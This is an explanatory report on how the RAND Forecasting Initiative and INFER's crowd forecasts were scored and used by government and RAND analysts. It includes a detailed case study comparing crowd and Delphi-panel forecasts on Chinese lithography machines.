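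The leaderboards for single topics are weaker evidence. On the 2024 board in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, 12 of the top 20 people had forecast on only one question, and another five on two or three. The leader scored −0.929 over 21 questions, but the person in third place scored −0.764 on just one. A single bold forecast that happened to be right would be enough to produce that score. One or two people on the board therefore have a real record on AI, while many others may have been lucky once.

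### The missing score for the crowd

These comparisons don't measure how accurate the crowd was. A forecaster with a relative score of −0.1 on a yes-or-no question might have a Brier score of 0.1 against the crowd's 0.2, or 0.7 against the crowd's 0.8. In the second case, both did worse than someone who answered 50 percent. If the whole crowd had become less accurate from one year to the next, the leaderboards would have looked much the same.

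The project does not appear to have published an overall Brier score for the crowd for any season or for all six years. It also does not appear to have published a calibration test, which would check whether events the crowd gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

Outsiders could do some of this work using the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, which preserves 298 scored questions with their outcomes. The other 111 published questions have no score. Some were conditional questions whose condition never came true, like the one about the length of a ceasefire. The staff voided at least one, about remote software jobs, because of their own error. Others may have been unresolved when the project closed, and questions with distant deadlines were the most likely to be. If long-range questions are also harder, as seems likely, the scored questions would make the crowd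 look more accurate than it was.

A useful calculation would compare the crowd forecast from a fixed time, such as 90 days, before each question closed with a simple alternative like equal probabilities for every answer or a projection from past data. The archive has daily crowd forecasts for many questions, including the one about the timing of a ceasefire. It has none for the 2020 question about machine-learning jobs, so anyone scoring that question would have only the final forecast.

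## How government and RAND analysts used the forecasts

Officials asked the project for forecasts, and RAND researchers based at least one published study on them. No known public source names a decision that a forecast changed. Any such decisions may have gone unreported, because much of the work was for intelligence and defence agencies, which rarely explain their decisions in public.

### What the project's own reviews report

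Most of the evidence comes from annual reviews written by the project's staff. The table lists the main uses that INFER reported for 2023 and that the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported for 2024.

| Subject | Who used or wanted the forecasts | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's nuclear capabilities and regional influence, 2023 | US government analysts | Regular reports for tracking the issue |
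| Semiconductor supply chains, 2023 | US government analysts | Reports on warning signs |
| Russian disinformation in Germany, 2024 | RAND's Information Warfare Research Team | A one-year outlook to help design countermeasures |
| African security, 2024 | RAND researchers | Future published commentaries |
| Global security hotspots, 2024 | An unnamed US government client | Greater awareness of unlikely, high-impact events |
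| Chinese lithography, 2024 | RAND researchers | Comparison with analysts' forecasts, then policy proposals |

For its work on Iran, INFER ran workshops where experts from inside and outside the intelligence and defence agencies broke the issue into questions for the crowd to forecast. Its staff then sent analysts "snapshot reports". The October report on Iran included a language model's summary of the forecasters' rationales, and the November report had a heatmap showing which way each forecast pointed on the larger issue.

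The work for the unnamed client covered economic crises in South America and Africa, hostile action in the South China Sea and Yellow Sea, Chinese AI, and the conflict in Syria. Its influence would be hard to trace even with full access. If a 5 percent forecast leads an official to prepare for a crisis that never comes, there may be no visible evidence that the forecast had any effect.

INFER came closest to describing an effect on its audience when it wrote about the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. INFER's crowd and the attendees answered the same questions about AI's effect on mass media and misinformation. INFER reported "striking differences" in how the two groups saw the immediate risks, which led to further discussion at the event. It did not include the forecasts in its review, and it did not report that anyone changed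 their mind.

The project had a sponsor high in the intelligence community. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists INFER under the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence agencies. In 2021, Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the council would launch a forecasting platform in 2022. But the planned sites for government staff probably never opened, and sponsorship is not evidence that the council relied on the public site's forecasts.

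### Can China build its own lithography machines?

The best-documented use of the forecasts concerns the machines that print circuits onto chips. Export controls have kept the most advanced ones out of China, so the controls' long-term effect depends partly on whether China can build its own. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water, can make chips down to what the industry calls 7 nanometres. More advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML has produced commercially.

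In autumn 2024 Ying Yi Dang, a technology policy fellow at RAND, worked with RFI staff on two questions. The first was whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of high-volume manufacturing, set at 140 wafers an hour, before 1 January 2026. (A wafer is the silicon disc that chips are cut from.) The second was whether one would produce EUV machines capable of 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030. Dang told RFI that her team would compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and use the results to help develop policy proposals.

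RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. The experts were six specialists, including an AI governance researcher and an expert on semiconductor supply chains. They took part in a Delphi panel, a method that RAND invented in the 1950s, and made three rounds of anonymous forecasts in one day, with discussion in between. The crowd was 80 RFI forecasters, about half of whom the platform had recognised for high accuracy, and they had five weeks. These details come from *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* ("RAND wants to predict the future of China's lithography machines, but it asked the wrong question", 2026), a critical commentary by the Chinese outlet Guancha on the web portal NetEase (网易).

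| Forecast | DUV before 2026 | EUV before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, early November 2024 | 25% | 32% |
| Crowd, final | 37% | 45% |
| Delphi panel, final | 25% | 10% |

The early November figures are from one forecaster's page at the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which showed the crowd forecast at the time.

RAND treated the answer to the DUV question as "no" and credited the panel with being 12 percentage points more accurate. In Brier scores, the panel's forecast works out at 0.13 and the crowd's at 0.27. One question cannot show which method is better, because the lower forecast always scores better when the answer is "no". Even if the true chance had been 37 percent, as the crowd thought, the panel would still have scored better 63 percent of the time.

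The panel's lead also depended on when RAND closed the question. In early November the crowd's forecast was 25 percent, the same as the panel's final forecast. According to the commentary on NetEase, people who made their first forecast in the final week raised the crowd's probability. If RAND calculated the final figure in the same way as the one on the forecaster's page, closing the question a few weeks earlier would have produced a tie.

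Many of the late forecasters argued that political will and money would make up for the lack of time, but the experts thought there was too little time. They agreed that the basic DUV technology was no secret and that China had ASML machines to study. But the lenses, moving stages, control software and light-sensitive chemicals all had to be ready together, and the deadline was little more than a year away.

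The groups were much further apart on EUV. The experts pointed out that ASML had needed more than twenty years, and they expected export controls to tighten further. The crowd put more weight on how quickly China had caught up in 5G, quantum computing and electric cars. The commentary also lists late-2025 reports of a Chinese EUV prototype among the crowd's reasons, which must be a mistake because forecasting had closed a year earlier.

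Both groups were imperfect tests of their methods. On the panel, one expert initially gave EUV a 75 percent chance, but by the third round everyone's estimate was between 10 and 15 percent. Good arguments or pressure to conform could explain the change. The Delphi method uses anonymity to reduce such pressure, but RAND had added an open discussion after the first round.

The commentary mainly criticises the crowd as too young and inexperienced to judge a specialised industry. Nearly two-thirds were under 36, but RAND did not know their professional backgrounds, so the claim that they lacked experience with semiconductors is a guess. A clearer problem is that the RFI staff had announced in advance that they would not score either question, because the client was interested in "a longer time horizon". The forecasters therefore had less reason than usual to research the questions carefully or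 revise their answers.

The DUV forecast arrived late as an aid to policy. The report came out four months after the deadline in the question, though RAND may have shared the forecast privately before then. According to the commentary, RAND stressed that the main purpose was to improve forecasting methods. The study is good evidence that RAND researchers used the crowd's forecasts, but not that the forecasts affected export controls.

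Guancha's commentators also objected that RAND had asked about the wrong thing. China already owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines. The commentators cited an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the roughly 90 bought in 2024 alone could support production of millions of 7-nanometre wafers. How many AI chips China can make therefore depends on how well it can maintain and use its imported machines, as well as on whether it can replace them. This is a fair criticism of relying on the two questions alone, though both are still relevant to what happens if imports stop.

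### How much depends on the wording

Some sources cited in a commentary on NetEase (网易) put the speed of the SSA800, a machine from the Chinese company SMEE, at nearly 200 wafers an hour, well above the threshold in RFI's DUV question. According to the commentary, the machine had entered trials at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but its precision, reliability and delivery in quantity were unproven. If the reported speed is right, the answer to the question depends on whether a machine still in trials is "capable of" high-volume manufacturing.

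The speed may well be wrong. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* with The Substrate. The forecast describes the SSA800 as existing "mostly in statements and industry rumors" and a machine from another company, Yuliangsheng, as more advanced. SMIC was reportedly testing the Yuliangsheng machine in 2025, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, August 2026) put China's lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. RAND's "no" is therefore the most sensible reading, but the wording left some room for argument.

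The AI Futures Project called the RFI and Metaculus forecasts on lithography useful but criticised them for being sensitive to wording and lacking detailed reasoning and data. Its example was a Metaculus question about when China would make a "fully functional" EUV machine, which a single prototype might satisfy many years before China had machines that could make chips in large numbers. The RFI question is better in this respect because it sets a minimum speed, but it still does not require any chipmaker to use the machine.

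The complaint about reasoning is only partly fair to the RFI, because its forecasters wrote rationales. But readers can't tell from a crowd forecast of 45 percent which steps the crowd expected China to complete, or by when. The AI Futures Project's estimates are easier to check because they follow from a few dates in ASML's history.

For EUV, the group first counted 23 years from the start of commercial development in 1997 to 2020, when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used ASML's machines to produce 5-nanometre chips. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, and its efforts became more serious around 2021. Adding 23 years to each date gives 2038 and 2044. The group then compared China's 2025 prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's machines reached 5-nanometre production 12 to 14 years later, and at the same pace China would get there between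 2037 and 2039. Using the same two methods, the group estimated that Chinese DUV machines would reach 7-nanometre production between 2032 and 2038.

These dates are for large-scale commercial use, a stricter test than the RFI's. ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production. Subtracting three years from the group's EUV dates brings them closer to the RFI's test and gives a range of 2034 to 2041, still well after the 2030 deadline.

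That favours the panel's 10 percent over the crowd's 45 percent, but it relies on one company's history, and the AI Futures Project itself calls the dates a starting point. China could move faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has recruited former ASML staff and can use AI in its research. But its suppliers have less experience than ASML's did, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior machines.

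### Why agencies have been slow to adopt crowd forecasts

The research team on the lithography study wanted the forecasts and helped write the questions. Earlier government programmes often had no such user, which Ciocca and colleagues give as one reason they stalled. Some advanced the science of forecasting, but it was unclear who would use the results. Officials also found it harder to see the benefit of a forecasting system than of, say, a stealth aircraft. A promising method could also stall because research agencies stopped funding it once they had shown that it worked, while operating agencies wanted a more finished product.

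They interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts to find out what would make a new platform useful. Open Philanthropy, which also funded INFER, paid for the paper. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words. The intelligence community's standards define "likely" as anything from 55 to 80 percent. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most people gave a figure between 50 and 75 percent. One policymaker wanted forecasts rounded to the nearest 5 percent so that they would not seem more precise than they were.

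They also wanted to know who had made a forecast and why, and to see it in briefings they already read, such as the president's daily intelligence brief. The project's rationales and snapshot reports partly met these demands. There is no public evidence that its forecasts regularly appeared in such briefings.

It was harder to agree on what to require of analysts. Some forecasting specialists wanted to make them include crowd forecasts in their work, but officials worried that this would be too rigid. Most interviewees preferred to require only that analysts explain any disagreement with the crowd. Analysts might still resent having to answer to a public crowd that had not seen their classified evidence. One interviewee thought analysts gave that evidence too much credit because "people have been conditioned to think that classified info is gospel."

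The Federation of American Scientists, in its memo for the administration that took office in 2025, blamed "internal politics" for much of the failure to bring forecasting into intelligence analysis. The memo did not elaborate, but ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* suggests that one likely problem is that scores show who was wrong, including senior people. ARLIS therefore advised hierarchical organisations to keep participants anonymous to their peers and to emphasise teamwork over competition, because competition could make people "look bad".

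The memo proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start a new pilot and named the RFI as a possible host. Officials would help write the questions and have a simple way to request forecasts. The office would also review how forecasts had influenced decisions and what happened afterwards. Such a review would have provided the evidence missing from INFER's and RAND's accounts.

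It would also test the main argument for funding forecasting. The memo quotes an estimate by Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, that forecasting the results of individual strategies one percentage point more accurately could be worth tens of billions of dollars, given the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But better forecasts save money only if they lead someone to choose a different strategy.

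Ciocca and colleagues considered Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform, a possible model. By April 2021, about a year after its launch, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made forecasts on it. This shows that a government can persuade its staff to take part, but not that ministers acted on the results. The evidence for INFER's influence has the same gap.

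In 2022, interviewees gave an average probability of 74 percent that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. Some of their optimism probably came from the expected launch of INFER's government sites, and 74 percent looks high now that the project has closed. The government could still adopt a platform in time, since the deadline falls between 2027 and 2032.

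### Forecasts as a supplement to analysis

The case for using crowd forecasts alongside expert analysis is stronger than the case for replacing it with them. ARLIS advised decision-makers to listen to both and to use the crowd as a check on the experts. It argued that a change in the crowd forecast could signal a changing situation, and that comparing groups could reveal differences in what they expected, such as between operational staff and their leaders. ARLIS attributed these benefits to unnamed decision-makers, and it was being paid to provide the method it was promoting.

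The first benefit depends on the crowd reacting quickly, which INFER's crowd seems not to have done before Russia invaded Ukraine. The lithography study illustrates the second, which does not depend on speed. An analyst who saw 10 percent from the panel and 45 percent from the crowd would learn more by asking whether China's success with electric cars is a good guide to its chances with EUV machines, since the two groups disagreed about that. Averaging the two forecasts would teach the analyst little.

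In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) of RAND make a similar case. They want analysts to combine forecasting with the structured techniques they already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which analysts argue from an opponent's point of view. Forecasting would help them ask more precise questions and express their uncertainty in numbers. Analysts should resist this less than a system that competes with them, but they could still ignore the crowd's forecasts.

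RAND tried to build these habits among its own researchers. The six Pro Forecasters it hired as adjuncts were to mentor analysts and help them use changing forecasts in their research. One of them, Scott Eastman, expected the forecasters to learn from RAND's subject experts in return. The Federation of American Scientists reports that basic training in avoiding biases improved accuracy in the intelligence community's early tournaments, which gave some reason to expect the mentoring to work. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the RAND study, lists more forecaster training among its recommendations. RAND does not appear to have published any test of whether its analysts' forecasts improved.
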